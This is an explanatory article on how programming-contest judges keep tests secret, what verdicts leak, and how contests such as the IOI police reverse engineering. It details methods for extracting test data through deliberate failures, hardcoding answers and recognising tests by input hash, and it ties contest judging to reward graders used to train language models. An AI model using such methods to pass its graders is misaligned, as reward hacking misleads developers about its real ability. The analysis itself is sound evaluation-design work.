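# Hidden test data and precomputed answer tables in programming contests

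## How does a contest judge decide that a program is correct?

In a programming contest, people write programs to solve set problems within a fixed time. Each problem statement describes the input a program will read, the output it must print, and the limits on the input, such as a whole number between 1 and a million. In most contests, an automatic system called the judge compiles each program, runs it on inputs the organisers prepared beforehand, and returns a verdict such as accepted, wrong answer or time limit exceeded. Contestants do not see most of these inputs during the contest. If they did, they could work out the right outputs by any means and submit a program that only printed them.

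Contestants sometimes compute answers before they submit and write them into the source code as constants. Such an answer table can be a good solution rather than a trick, depending on which inputs it covers and what a judge means by "correct".

### One submission from upload to verdict

The *Judging Notes* for the 2025 Yokohama regional of the ICPC, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, describe a typical procedure. A team uploads at most 256 KB of source code. The code waits in a queue until a judging machine is free, according to the team manual of DOMjudge (2024), the contest software that Yokohama used the year before. The machine then compiles the program. If compilation fails or takes more than 30 seconds, the judge returns a compiler error and the team loses only time.

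If a program compiles, the judge runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the machine and gives all teams the same conditions. In Yokohama the program had one processor core and 2 GB of memory, and it could not open or write files. The judge starts a new instance of the program for each test, as ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) explain, so a program cannot carry anything over from one test to the next. The program reads the test input and prints its output, which the judge collects.

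The judge gives each run its own verdict. It aborts a run that exceeds the problem's time limit. It reports a runtime error if the program crashes, and also if the program ends with a non-zero exit code (the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops), even if the printed answer was right. The judge checks the output only after that. It accepts the submission if every run was correct. Otherwise the team gets a single failing verdict, and if runs failed in different ways, the Yokohama organisers did not promise which failure they would report.

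The time limit lets a contest require an efficient method, not just a working one. Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, advise ICPC judges to write deliberately slow solutions as well as the intended ones, time both, and set the limit between the two. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for the files that make up a contest problem, requires by default that the limit be at least twice the running time of the slowest solution that should pass, and that the fastest solution that should fail take at least one and a half times the limit. If the slowest good solution takes 1.2 seconds, the limit is 2.4 seconds, rounded up to 3, and a deliberately slow solution must take at least 4.5 seconds.

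### The tests and the programs that guard them

Sample tests are the few inputs and answers that the organisers print in the problem statement. They show the format and help contestants notice when they have misread the problem. Secret tests are inputs that contestants do not see during the contest, and judges rely mainly on these to tell right programs from wrong ones. Under the Kattis format, a program has to pass every sample and secret test.

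Another program, the input validator, checks that every test input obeys the limits in the problem statement. For a problem about two jagged curves from the 2024/2025 North America Championship, it had to check that the number of points on each curve was in range and that the points were ordered from left to right. Contestants don't need to check this themselves, because ICPC guarantees that its tests respect the stated bounds. The status of answer tables depends on this guarantee. According to Kattis' *Changelog* (2025), problem setters can now also test the validators by supplying broken test data that they must reject.

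The other program is the checker, called an output validator or output verifier in some formats, which decides whether an output is correct for a given input. In the simplest case it compares the output with a stored answer, piece by piece, ignoring extra spaces. Kattis' default checker can also allow a tolerance for decimal numbers, so that 3.14000000e-2 matches 0.0314. When a problem has many right answers, as in "print any shortest route", comparison with one stored answer would reject correct programs, so the judges write a custom checker that examines the proposed route. A Kattis checker signals acceptance with exit code 42 and rejection with 43. These codes are unusual so that a crash isn't treated as a verdict. A checker that crashes will usually end with some other code, and the judging system then reports a malfunction.

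### Three styles of contest

In the ICPC, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with fewer penalty minutes. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its solution, plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt at it. A team that solves one problem an hour into the contest and another at two hours, with one rejected attempt at one of them, has 60 + 120 + 20 = 200 penalty minutes. Rejected attempts at a problem that the team never solves add no penalty.

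The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school pupils, who compete alone and can earn partial credit. The rules of the IOI (2026) set three tasks on each of two days. Each task is worth up to 100 points, which are divided among its subtasks. One subtask might allow only small inputs, so that a slow but correct method earns some points. A program's score for a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, so failing one test normally means scoring zero for the subtask. Contestants keep their best score for each subtask across all their submissions. Someone whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends with 70.

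The website Codeforces holds frequent online rounds, which last two hours by default. Its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, set out the standard rules about thirteen years ago. During the round, the judge runs each program on a set of pretests. After the round, it runs the programs that passed on the full set, called the system tests, and only those that pass again keep their points. A problem's value falls every minute, and each earlier attempt deducts 50 points. A 500-point problem solved after half an hour on the second attempt therefore scores 500 − 60 − 50 = 390. Contestants can also "hack" another contestant's program by submitting a test input that makes it fail.

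Codeforces said in its early introduction for newcomers that there were usually 2 to 10 pretests and warned that they did not check a solution completely. That description is probably out of date. In May 2026 a contestant who posts as Radewoosh wrote that the pretests now often seem to be the same as the system tests, and a round author reports in *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming* that a Codeforces coordinator asked for them to be the same in every problem. Both complain that contestants have not been told this.

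### Why a pass is evidence and not proof

*Structure, Scoring and Purpose of Computing Competitions* (Cormack, Munro and colleagues, 2006) describes an ICPC solution as a program that handles all valid inputs correctly, which the judges then test "as exhaustively as possible on blind test data". For most problems, these tests are far from exhaustive, so passing them does not prove that a program is correct. The championship problem about curves, for example, allowed up to 100,000 points on each curve, so judges could run only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

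Incorrect programs sometimes score well. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) searched the IOI tasks of 2003 to 2005 for incorrect methods that were easy to find, easy to write and scored far too well. One task asked for a rectangle containing exactly a given number of points. A crude search that stopped shortly before the time limit and printed the best rectangle found so far earned 80 points out of 100, while several contestants with a correct but somewhat slow method got about 40. In another task, a game played with two heaps of tokens, the incorrect strategy of always making the heaps equal earned 70 points because the heaps started at similar sizes in almost all the tests.

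Better tests would have caught the false strategy in the heap game, but Forišek argues that for some tasks no tests are good enough. One example is finding the smallest number of colours needed to colour a map-like network (a planar graph) so that no two neighbours share a colour. The answer is never more than 4, and the cases with answers 1 and 2 are easy to recognise. A program that solves those cases correctly and otherwise guesses 3 or 4 by flipping a coin will pass at least half the tests on average, whichever tests the judges choose. The IOI of that time gave points test by test, so such a program could expect at least half the marks. All-or-nothing scoring for groups of tests is a strong remedy here. If a group contains twenty networks that need 3 or 4 colours, the program will pass them all only about once in a million attempts.

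Preparing test cases does not help against a program that is wrong only very rarely. Forišek's example is a program that counts how often a short text occurs in a long one by comparing hash values, which are short numbers computed from the texts, instead of the texts themselves. The program errs only when two different texts have the same hash value, and judges cannot prepare such a case in advance because they do not know which hash function a contestant will use.

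Deciding whether a program is correct is also hard in theory. Given a correct program and any logical formula built from true-or-false variables, one can add a few lines at the start of the program that read the first bits of the input as values for the variables and print a wrong answer if those values make the formula true. The altered program is correct exactly when no values make the formula true. A method that could always tell correct programs from incorrect ones could therefore also determine whether any formula can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), for which no efficient general method is known.

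Judges therefore settle for good evidence that a program is correct. Verhoeff and colleagues tell problem setters to include both boundary and ordinary cases, to use many separate tests when a program could guess a yes-or-no answer, and to check after the contest whether the judge accepted any program it should have rejected. Problem packages often include deliberately wrong solutions so that setters can see whether the tests catch them. Some wrong solutions still seem to pass. A Codeforces user, Hallowno4, reported in 2026 that a friend's program had passed the system tests without using what was arguably the problem's central idea. This is one contestant's account, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

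All this assumes that the author wrote the program without knowing the tests. If the author knew them, a pass may be no evidence that the program is correct, however well the judges chose their inputs.

### Three programs that pass the same tests

A toy problem makes the difference visible:

```
Problem:        count the primes
Input:          one whole number n, with 1 ≤ n ≤ 10
Output:         how many primes are not greater than n
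Sample input:   5
Sample output:  3
```

Suppose that the secret tests are n = 1, n = 4 and n = 10, with the answers 0, 2 and 4. A general solution computes the answer from the definition. In the programming language Python it could look like this:

```
n = int(input())
count = 0
for k in range(2, n + 1):
    if all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k)):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

An answer table stores the result for every n that the statement allows and looks it up:

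```
table = [0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4]
n = int(input())
print(table[n - 1])
```

Test-specific code knows only the judging inputs, here the sample and the three secret tests, and prints 0 for anything else:

```
known = {1: 0, 4: 2, 5: 3, 10: 4}
n = int(input())
print(known.get(n, 0))
```

The judge accepts all three programs. If the organisers replace the secret tests with n = 2, 7 and 9, which are just as valid, the general solution and the answer table pass again. The test-specific code fails because it prints 0 for each test, and the correct answers are 1, 4 and 4.

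A program is correct if it prints the right output, within the time and memory limits, for every input that the problem statement allows. The answer table is correct because it does this for all ten allowed inputs, however its author obtained the numbers. It contains no method for finding primes and would fail at n = 11, but the statement rules out that input and the input validator enforces the statement. The test-specific code is incorrect because it gives right answers for only four of the ten inputs, and the judge accepts it only because those four are the ones it tests. The IOI makes nearly the same distinction. Its rules against cheating cover contestants who extract the test data and fit a program to it, but only if the program would solve significantly fewer tests after the organisers swapped in an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed.

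With only ten possible inputs, the judges could test them all, and passing would prove a program correct, at least if it always gives the same output for the same input. Code that stored the answer to every test would then be a complete answer table. If n could be as large as a billion, a complete table would no longer fit under the judge's limit on source length, but code that stored the answers to four judging inputs would be as short as before.

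### The same procedure as a training signal

Developers of language models use a very similar procedure to teach them to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from a training grader, an automatic test run whose result is the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a minimal one, which saves the model's program next to a file of tests, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Some developers instead reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the all-or-nothing rule. Under either rule, the reward depends only on the tests, so a wrongly accepted program, an incorrect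 one that passes every test, gets the same reward as a correct one.

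## How do contests keep test data secret, and what do they reveal?

Contest organisers prevent contestants and their programs from accessing the test files, and they restrict who may talk to whom until the contest is over. But contestants need to know whether their programs passed, and each verdict reveals a little about the tests. Contests differ in how much detail they add to the verdict and in whether they publish the tests afterwards.

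### Keeping test files away from programs

Judges usually share a contest problem as a package of files. ICPC's *Contest Tools & Standards* (2026) lists Kattis' package format among its official standards. Sample tests go in `data/sample` and secret tests in `data/secret`. Each secret test has an input file and an answer file, and setters can add a description, a hint or a picture (Kattis, *Directory structure*).

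The folder a test is in affects what a contestant sees after failing it. Kattis defines a setting called `full_feedback`, which is on by default for sample tests and off for secret ones. When it is on, a contestant whose program fails a test sees the input, the expected output, the program's output and any error messages. Setters can turn it on for a single secret test or a whole group, which could be useful in a programming course, or leave it off and supply only a hint.

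A program could also try to read the tests from the judging machine's disk and print the stored answer for the current input. To prevent this, the Kattis format requires the judge to run each submission in a working directory that contains no test data except files that the current test is meant to supply. Everything else in the directory comes from the contestant or from code that the setters add to every submission.

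A program run in a clean directory can still look elsewhere on the disk. *CCS System Requirements*, by Clevenger and Niemelä, requires the software that runs the ICPC World Finals to prevent programs from reading any files, starting other programs or using the network. Organisers must be able to run the judging on machines that no team can reach. Judges can open and download the test inputs and answers through their accounts, but teams cannot do so through theirs. The software must also cope with a faulty checker, because a bug in the checker could let a malicious program write its own feedback files. Since programs cannot read files or use the network, anything a contestant has learned about the tests has to fit into the source code, and judges limit its length.

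Interactive problems may have no fixed test data to find. The contestant's program exchanges messages with the judges' program, for example to play a game. The judges' program can adapt its replies to what it receives, and Verhoeff and colleagues note that it can choose replies likely to expose a mistake.

Other secrecy rules in the package format work only if people follow them. Setters can enter an embargo date, before which nobody should put the package in a public archive or online judge. If they give a date without a time, the embargo ends at midnight UTC at the start of that day, which can be too early. For a contest in Seattle on 15 November, an embargo until 15 November would end at 4 p.m. on the 14th, before the contest began.

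Not every contest can use these settings. They are part of the 2023 draft of the format, which Kattis' *Problem Package Format Specification* described as not yet widely supported. The specification advised setters for official ICPC contests to use only a subset of the older version unless they had talked to their technical staff. An ICPC contest may therefore have to rely on its judging software and staff for the same protection.

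### Testing the tests in secret

Because the tests are secret, nobody outside the judging team can point out a weak one before the contest. The judges have to check the tests themselves, using the deliberately wrong solutions in the package. The Kattis format sorts these solutions into folders by how they should fail. A program in the folder for wrong answers has to print a wrong answer on at least one test and must not fail in any other way. A program in the folder for slow solutions has to exceed the time limit at least once. Setters can also specify more exact requirements, for instance that a slow solution pass all the easy tests and run out of time on a hard one. If one of these programs behaves differently, either the tests or the setters' expectations are wrong.

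Kattis' example package, for a problem called heightprofile, has four accepted solutions, five slow ones and six wrong ones. According to their file names, one wrong solution fails because of an unstable sort and another because of a parsing error. Verhoeff and colleagues ask ICPC judges to write the slow solutions cleverly, because the tests must reject a slow method even when a skilled contestant has coded it well. They add that unintended solutions are sometimes surprisingly good.

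This check shows only that the tests catch the mistakes the judges thought of, and contestants make others. The format also does not require any wrong solutions, so a package with one correct solution and a single secret test can be valid.

### Keeping people apart

At the IOI, the adults who accompany the contestants are the people most likely to leak a task. Delegation leaders see the tasks before the contest so that they can translate the statements for their contestants. The IOI rules for 2026 therefore impose a quarantine from when the organisers present a day's tasks to the General Assembly, the meeting of the delegations, until the competition ends the following day. Contestants and leaders may not communicate during the quarantine, directly or through others. A contestant who breaks it may be disqualified, and if a leader or another member of the delegation breaks it, all of that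 delegation's contestants may be disqualified.

This protects the whole task, not just the tests. A leader who knew only the statement could work out a solution and pass it on, which would help a contestant more than a few test inputs would.

The competition room rules block other ways of getting the test data. Contestants may not bring in phones, watches, printed notes or storage devices. They may use the network only to access the contest system, and even a single "ping", a message that only checks whether another machine responds, can lead to disqualification. They can download a sample grader to test their programs, but it differs from the official one.

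Contestants may also ask the organisers questions, which could reveal something about the tests. The IOI's Scientific Committee answers questions about tasks only with "yes", "no", "no comment" or a note that the question is invalid. It generally says yes or no only where it considers the task statement wrong, ambiguous or potentially confusing. For example, if a task mentions a sequence of numbers, contestants should not assume that the numbers are all different unless the statement implies it. A contestant who asks will probably get "no comment", and so won't learn whether the tests contain repeated numbers.

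ICPC judges have a looser arrangement. Verhoeff and colleagues mention that many judging teams discuss problems on a private platform such as Discord or Slack. Each problem's author writes a short summary of the main idea and the awkward cases, which contestants must not see until after the contest. The author should also keep it from the other judges at first, so that they solve the problem independently and are more likely to notice a mistake. The guidelines also ask for original problems, because an old one would favour teams that already knew it. If an earlier contest had published its data, those teams might know the tests too.

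### When the tests become public

The IOI releases its tests soon after each competition day, which makes it easier to check and dispute grades. During a scheduled analysis session, contestants and leaders can view the test cases in the competition area and use the contestants' workstations to check the grades. A leader who finds a mistake can file an appeal until one hour before the day's final General Assembly meeting. If the committee accepts an appeal and regrades a task, any contestant's score may rise or fall.

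The IOI also restricts changes to the tests after the contest starts. The committee may add test data only when the data in the grading system differ significantly from what it intended before the contest, for instance because an upload went wrong. It may not write a new test just to catch a bad program that has passed.

Outsiders can obtain the tests after the contest. The IOI published test data and supplementary material for every task of the 2025 competition, and IOI's *Just finished* lists the test cases next to the solutions. Before 1994, a human evaluator sat behind the competitor's computer and typed in the test data, so secrecy must have worked differently then.

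Some ICPC regionals also publish all their test data and solutions. After the Pacific Northwest Division 2 contest of November 2025, the judges posted their solutions and test data, labeled "Secret Judges' Data", for all 13 problems (ICPC, *Solutions and Judges' Data*, 2025). Teams can use these files to find out why a program failed, and anyone can look for wrong programs that the tests would have accepted.

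Codeforces releases less of its test data. About fifteen years ago, MikeMirzayanov announced that users would be able to open a submission and see the tests the judge had run it on, though only the first part of very long tests would appear. Downloadable archives with the full tests, or the programs that generate them, were to follow. Seven years ago a user commented that the full tests had not come, and in 2026 people were still asking for them.

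One of them was captainkhan (2026), who wrote *A kind request to Codeforces* after their program failed the second test of a problem. Codeforces often packs many small cases into one test file, and this one held about 9,260. The judge reported that the program had printed 6 instead of 3 in case 441. The page cut off the input with three dots before that case, so captainkhan could see the correct answer but not the input it was for.

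In the original post, MikeMirzayanov said he was concerned about copying. Codeforces puts a lot of work into its problems, and its licence forbids other automatic judges to use the tests, even with a changed problem statement. Codeforces also keeps accepting submissions to old problems, so someone with the full data could pass with test-specific code. An annual contest like the IOI doesn't face this risk, because it uses a set of tests once in competition and then has no need to hide it. The risk can't be the main reason for the cut-off, though, since Codeforces shows short tests in full.

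In practice, Codeforces has never released the data for its long tests. Users have to trust the verdict or try to recreate the failing input themselves. Developers who want to train language models on these problems also lack the complete tests they need.

### What a failed attempt reveals and costs

ICPC regionals differ in the feedback they give during the contest. In Yokohama, teams saw no results for individual tests, and the single overall verdict could report any of a program's failures. Under the stricter World Finals requirements, the judge goes through the test files in alphabetical order and must return the verdict for the first one that fails. If a program is too slow on file 07 and wrong on file 12, the verdict is always "time limit exceeded".

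Teams need not learn which file it was. PC², one of the two contest systems that ICPC lists, shows a team its submission's number, language, problem, time and verdict, according to ICPC's *Team Guide for the PC2 Contest Control System*. The World Finals software must also provide a more detailed data feed for other programs, such as scoreboards. The feed gives the number of test files for each problem and a verdict for each test run. Under Clevenger and Niemelä's access rules, even a public account can read the run results for submissions that arrived before the scoreboard froze.

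The Northern Eurasia Finals, which select teams for the World Finals, tell teams much more. Under ICPC Northern Eurasia's *Contest Rules*, a rejected team learns the type of error and the number of the test that its program failed. The samples come first, in the order of the problem statement, and the organisers try to put easier tests before harder ones. The test number therefore helps teams distinguish between failures that would get the same verdict in Yokohama. If a problem has two samples, a failure on test 3 suggests a basic mistake, while a program that gets as far as test 40 before failing probably has trouble with a large or unusual input.

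In ICPC contests, rejected attempts add penalty minutes only on problems a team eventually solves, so a team that expects never to solve a problem can submit to it any number of times without hurting its rank.

The IOI shows contestants their score for every subtask. If a contestant doesn't fully solve a subtask, the grading system reports the first of the tests with the lowest score. It gives the test's number and a reason, such as a wrong output or a timeout, but not the input or the program's output. The tests keep the same order in every submission. If the system reports a timeout on test 4 of a subtask for one program and a wrong output on test 9 for the next, and both failures score zero, the contestant knows that the second program did better on test 4.

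Failed attempts don't lower a contestant's score at the IOI, because contestants keep their best score for each subtask. But for each task they may submit at most 50 programs, and no more than one a minute until the last 15 minutes of the contest. In a five-hour contest, the cap matters more than the waiting time, because someone who submitted to a task every minute would use up all 50 attempts in less than an hour.

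Under MikeMirzayanov's default rules for a standard Codeforces round, a contestant whose program fails learns the number of the first failed pretest and the type of failure. A failed attempt carries a 50-point deduction unless the program does not compile or fails on the first pretest. The deduction is heavier for easy problems relative to the points lost through delay. A 500-point problem loses 2 points a minute, so 50 points equal 25 minutes of delay, while a 2,500-point problem loses 10 points a minute, so 50 points equal 5 minutes.

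If a program passes the pretests, the contestant sees only "pretests passed" until the system tests are over. How well this predicts the final result depends on how much the pretests and system tests differ. If they are the same, a program that passes during the round will almost certainly pass again, unless its running time is close to the limit. Radewoosh mentions a program that passed the first time and exceeded the time limit in the second run.

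Educational rounds on Codeforces use a variant of the ICPC rules. In *Educational Codeforces Round 189*, chillingjellyfish (2026) announced that the April 2026 round would add a 10-minute penalty for each incorrect submission before the full solution. After the contest, participants had 12 hours to copy any solution, test it on their own computers and try to hack it. Rounds for less experienced contestants can work the same way. In *Codeforces Round 1076 (Div. 3)*, KluydQ (2026) explained that the judge would then run all accepted programs again on the inputs from successful hacks, so some of the tests that decide the result in these rounds do not exist until the contest is over.

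| Contest | Who sees the tests, and when | What a failed run reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC regional, Yokohama 2025 | Judges during the contest; some other regionals publish theirs afterwards | One overall verdict, with no test number | 20 minutes if the team later solves the problem; compiler errors are free |
| ICPC World Finals software | Judges during the contest | The verdict for the first failing file; PC² does not show teams which file it was | Penalty minutes if the team later solves the problem; compiler errors are free |
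| ICPC Northern Eurasia Finals | Judges during the contest | Type of error and test number | 20 minutes under the general ICPC guidelines, if the team later solves the problem |
| IOI 2026 | Contestants and leaders at the analysis session after each day; for 2025, the public afterwards | Score for each subtask, plus the number and failure reason of one test in each unsolved subtask | No points; at most 50 submissions per task, one a minute until the last 15 minutes |
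| Codeforces, standard round | Users after the system tests, but only the first part of long tests | Type of failure and number of the first failed pretest | 50 points if the contestant later solves the problem; failing to compile or failing the first pretest is free |

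## Can contestants work out the secret tests from verdicts?

A contestant can learn about a secret test by submitting a program that checks one property of the input and deliberately fails in a way that depends on the result. Suppose the program loops forever if the first number in the input is even and prints nonsense if it is odd. A verdict of "time limit exceeded" then means that the number is even. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek classes this as a covert channel, the computer-security term for a way of passing information that the system's designer did not intend.

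In 2015 a former contestant outlined a complete attack in the comments under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings. The example task takes only three integers as input. If each is 32 bits long, 96 submissions, each revealing one bit, are enough to recover all three. The attacker can then compute the answer with a method far too slow for the judge and submit a program that just prints it.

The IOI has since cut its limit from 100 submissions per task to 50, according to its *Minutes of the Meetings held in Tehran, Iran* (2017), so 96 submissions would now be too many. But a program can fail on purpose in at least four ways: by printing a wrong answer, running too long, using too much memory or ending with a non-zero exit code. With four possible outcomes, each submission can reveal two bits, so the attack takes 48 submissions and leaves two for the answer.

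### What fifty verdicts can carry

The number of possible reports limits what any such attack can achieve. For each unsolved subtask, the IOI's system reports one test number and one reason. The 2026 IOI rules list six reasons for failure: wrong output, partially correct output, a timeout, a killed program, a non-zero return code and a protocol violation. A subtask with 30 tests can therefore produce 30 × 6 = 180 different failure reports, plus one report that the subtask is solved, for a total of 181.

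A report with 181 possible values carries at most log₂ 181 ≈ 7.5 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fifty submissions can produce at most 181⁵⁰ ≈ 2³⁷⁵ sequences of reports, so they carry at most about 375 bits. This limit holds even if the contestant chooses each program in response to earlier reports, because everything they learn comes from the sequence, which can distinguish at most about 2³⁷⁵ versions of the test data.

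This is the limit for one subtask, so a task with five such subtasks could yield five times as much, or 1,875 bits. Contestants can also learn from the score on a subtask that awards partial credit, but the IOI rounds scores to two decimal places, so a score between 0 and 100 adds less than 14 bits per submission.

A large input is far beyond these limits. A list of 100,000 thirty-bit numbers contains 3 million bits, 8,000 times as many as the 375 that the contestant can get from one subtask. They could find out the list's length or its largest number, but they couldn't reconstruct the list. This assumes they know nothing else about how the organisers made it. If they had the program that generated the list and lacked only a 64-bit random seed, 64 bits would be enough to reconstruct it.

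Tests with small answers are the most vulnerable. If each of the 30 tests has a yes-or-no answer, the answers contain only 30 bits in total. In principle, five reports could carry that much information, and the contestant would never need to see the inputs. Forišek likewise warns that the attack tends to be very successful when the answer is yes or no. If each answer were a number up to a billion, 30 answers would take about 900 bits, more than one subtask can reveal in 50 submissions.

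A real attack needs more than the minimum, because the final program also has to recognise which test it is running on, which it can do by computing a hash of the input. In the 2015 thread, a contestant described doing this in the IOI practice session. Their program had a bug and failed two tests in the largest subtask. They submitted programs that hashed the input to search for the hash values of those two tests, and eventually got full marks. The IOI's feedback that year gave only the number of tests with each verdict, such as 10 wrong answers and 5 timeouts. The attack still worked because the contestant's program was mostly correct and failed only two tests.

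Organisers can reduce the leak by reporting less. Forišek notes that running time and memory use can also reveal information. If a judge reported memory to the nearest megabyte, up to 256, a program could send 8 bits through that figure alone. The IOI withholds such details. Forišek doubts that every contest can stop the leak, and recommends choosing the judge's replies carefully and using good test data.

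### How many tests would rule out luck?

Even a contestant who learns nothing about the inputs can benefit from repeated submissions, because one of several wrong programs may pass by luck. If the judge drew its tests at random, we could calculate how many tests it would need to guard against this.

Let a program's error rate be the share of inputs on which it fails, for inputs from some fixed random source. If the error rate is p, the program passes n independently drawn tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a program that fails on at least 1% of inputs, this is at most 0.99ⁿ. To get that below 5%, the judge needs

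n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 tests. A program that passes them all has an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This means that a program with an error rate of 1% or more would get through at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a particular program that passed has a 95% chance of being good.

The calculation only works if the contestant fixed the program before the judge drew the tests. Suppose they prepare 50 programs and submit them in turn. The chance that at least one bad program passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. The judge now needs 50 × 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 688 tests. The same number is enough if the contestant writes each program after the previous one fails, as long as the judge reveals only whether a program passed every test. Until one passes, the contestant learns only that every program so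 far has failed, so they could have planned all 50 in advance.

More detailed feedback makes the problem much harder. Suppose each submission brings a pass-or-fail answer about some part of the tests, and the contestant uses every answer to choose what to write next. Fifty answers can form 2⁵⁰ different sequences, and each may lead to a different final program. To be safe against all of these, the judge needs 2⁵⁰ × 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Since 0.99ⁿ is less than e^(−n/100), it is enough to have

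n ≥ 100 × (50 ln 2 + ln 20) ≈ 3,765

or about 3,770 tests. Without that simplification the figure is 3,747. The union bound covers the worst case, in which the contestant makes perfect use of every answer. Few real contestants would come close, so 3,770 tests are enough to guarantee the result but may be more than a judge needs in practice.

Contest organisers can't apply these numbers directly, because they don't draw their tests independently from one source. They choose tests to catch particular mistakes and change them when unintended solutions pass. IOI's *Host Scientific Committee Report* (2023) describes this process for the 2022 contest. The committee wrote a solution for each subtask and checked that it failed the harder subtasks. Former contestants then tried the tasks. Some solved subtasks with methods that should not have worked, so the committee changed the test data or the time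 limits.

Thirty tests chosen by a careful setter may be better evidence than 299 random ones. If a program is wrong only when n = 1, and the judge draws n evenly from 1 to a million, 299 random tests will almost certainly miss the mistake, while any careful setter will include n = 1. But the 30 tests are not a random sample, so they can't justify a claim such as "the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence".

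### The IOI's rule against reverse engineering

The IOI relies on a rule to deal with contestants who extract test data. In 2017 Richard Peng, speaking for the International Scientific Committee, told the General Assembly that the committee preferred to give all contestants more feedback, even if a very small number might abuse it. According to the IOI minutes, he said the committee had seen reverse engineering many times in contests over the previous five years, and that it was extremely hard to design tasks that prevented it.

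The best-known disqualification from that period was for attacking the grader itself. In 2015 a contestant did this twice, first with a trick at compile time and then, after a warning, by starting a second process while the program ran. The IOI already had a rule against tampering with the grading system. But in the thread about this case, commenters asked whether the rules also forbade probing the test data through ordinary submissions, and nobody could point to a clear answer.

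The 2016 contest rules included a first version of a rule on working out the secret tests from verdicts. Peng later called that version somewhat ambiguous. A question from Latvia in 2017 implies that the assembly had decided against having the rule. Peng said that one contestant at the 2016 contest came within two test cases of solving a task by reverse engineering.

The assembly approved the 2017 contest rules, which included a revised version and a new limit of 50 submissions, by 39 votes to 4 with 16 abstentions. The new limit halves the information a contestant can extract, but the committee's stated reason for it was the load on the graders. The year before, five contestants had used all 100 submissions, while everyone else had stayed below 30 or 40.

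Under the rule, which the IOI still had in 2026, fitting a program to extracted test data is cheating only if the program would solve significantly fewer tests on an equivalent set. Peng explained that "equivalent" meant data from the same generators with a different random seed. The organisers can usually run this check because they keep the generators. After the 2022 contest, the host committee archived its task repository online, including the generators.

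Latvia objected that the line between cheating and not cheating was too unclear for such a serious accusation, and asked for a fixed percentage of lost tests as the threshold. Peng replied that no single percentage would work, because many tests belong to easier subtasks and the effect of a new seed depends on how many tests each generator produced. Peng confirmed to Sweden that a drop alone would not be enough to convict anyone. The committee would also need evidence that the contestant had deliberately reverse engineered the data, which was usually obvious from the code.

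Intent also mattered in another IOI meeting discussion, about asserts, which crash a program if a condition is false. Someone asked whether it would be illegal to put one in a branch of the code to see if the program reached it. According to the IOI record, the answer was yes, if the contestant was trying to reverse engineer.

Łącki (2022), in *ISC procedures and policies*, stresses that a contestant has to do both things, extract the data and use them to solve those particular tests. Contestants may extract information to debug a program that is meant to work in general. The policy, which is not binding, gives four examples of allowed behaviour:

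- adding asserts to help debug a solution;
- tuning a parameter that affects speed, so that the program finishes in time on all inputs;
- using different heuristics for different kinds of input, if the contestant defined the kinds without extracting information from the tests;
- deliberately writing a program that fails on a large set of valid inputs, in the hope that the tests contain none of them, if the contestant chose the set independently of the tests.

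The committee regards any code that tries to isolate an individual test as cheating or highly suspicious. Its example is code that checks whether an array has exactly 31,337 elements and the third one is 42, and if so runs a special procedure. Such conditions don't follow from the problem statement, and the special procedure doesn't solve the problem in general.

The rules of the Central European Olympiad in Informatics, CEOI (2024), are stricter. They forbid any attempt to reverse engineer the test data by abusing the feedback, even if the contestant never uses the result.

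### Borderline cases

The check with a new seed works well on programs that are wrong in a general way. In the heap game Forišek studied, new data from the same generator would probably again have heaps of similar sizes, so the false strategy of making them equal would do about as well as before. This agrees with the committee's last example, in which the contestant gambled on what the tests would contain and the organisers' generator was at fault.

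Programs that are too slow in theory can also pass honestly. IOI's *Agenda for the Meetings held in Baku, Azerbaijan* (2019) records a complaint that one such program had passed a subtask. A committee member replied that the program was a good enough solution with enough early exits. A new seed would probably change little unless the program had finished just within the time limit.

The criterion and the committee's examples seem to diverge when a contestant learns something general from the tests. Suppose someone uses asserts to discover that a task's sequences never contain repeated numbers, then writes a program that relies on this. The contestant did not choose the excluded inputs independently of the tests, so the committee's list does not cover this case. But if the generator never produces repeated numbers, the program would score just as well on tests generated from a new seed, so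 the criterion does not count it as cheating.

Lucky random choices are harder to classify. Suppose a heuristic makes random choices and solves each test with probability 0.9. It passes all 30 tests of a subtask in about 4% of attempts, so a contestant who submits it 50 times with different random choices has about an 89% chance of passing at least once. On new data the successful program should solve about 27 of the 30 tests, but because one failure normally means no points for the subtask, it would almost certainly get none. This is probably allowed, even though the score depends heavily on the particular tests. The contestant has not extracted any input, and Łącki's policy is that a lucky solution is not sufficient grounds for changing the tests or rejudging submissions.

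A program that solves 28 tests properly and recognises the other two by their hash values would lose about two tests under a new seed, fewer than the lucky heuristic loses. This is exactly the kind of code the committee calls suspicious, but a contestant could argue that 28 tests out of 30 is not "significantly fewer". A criterion based on points would catch this case better, but it would also catch the lucky heuristic, so the committee has to read the code.

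The criterion also doesn't help if the setters wrote every test by hand. There is no random seed to change, so someone would have to write a new set and decide that it was equivalent.

### Language models under the submission limit

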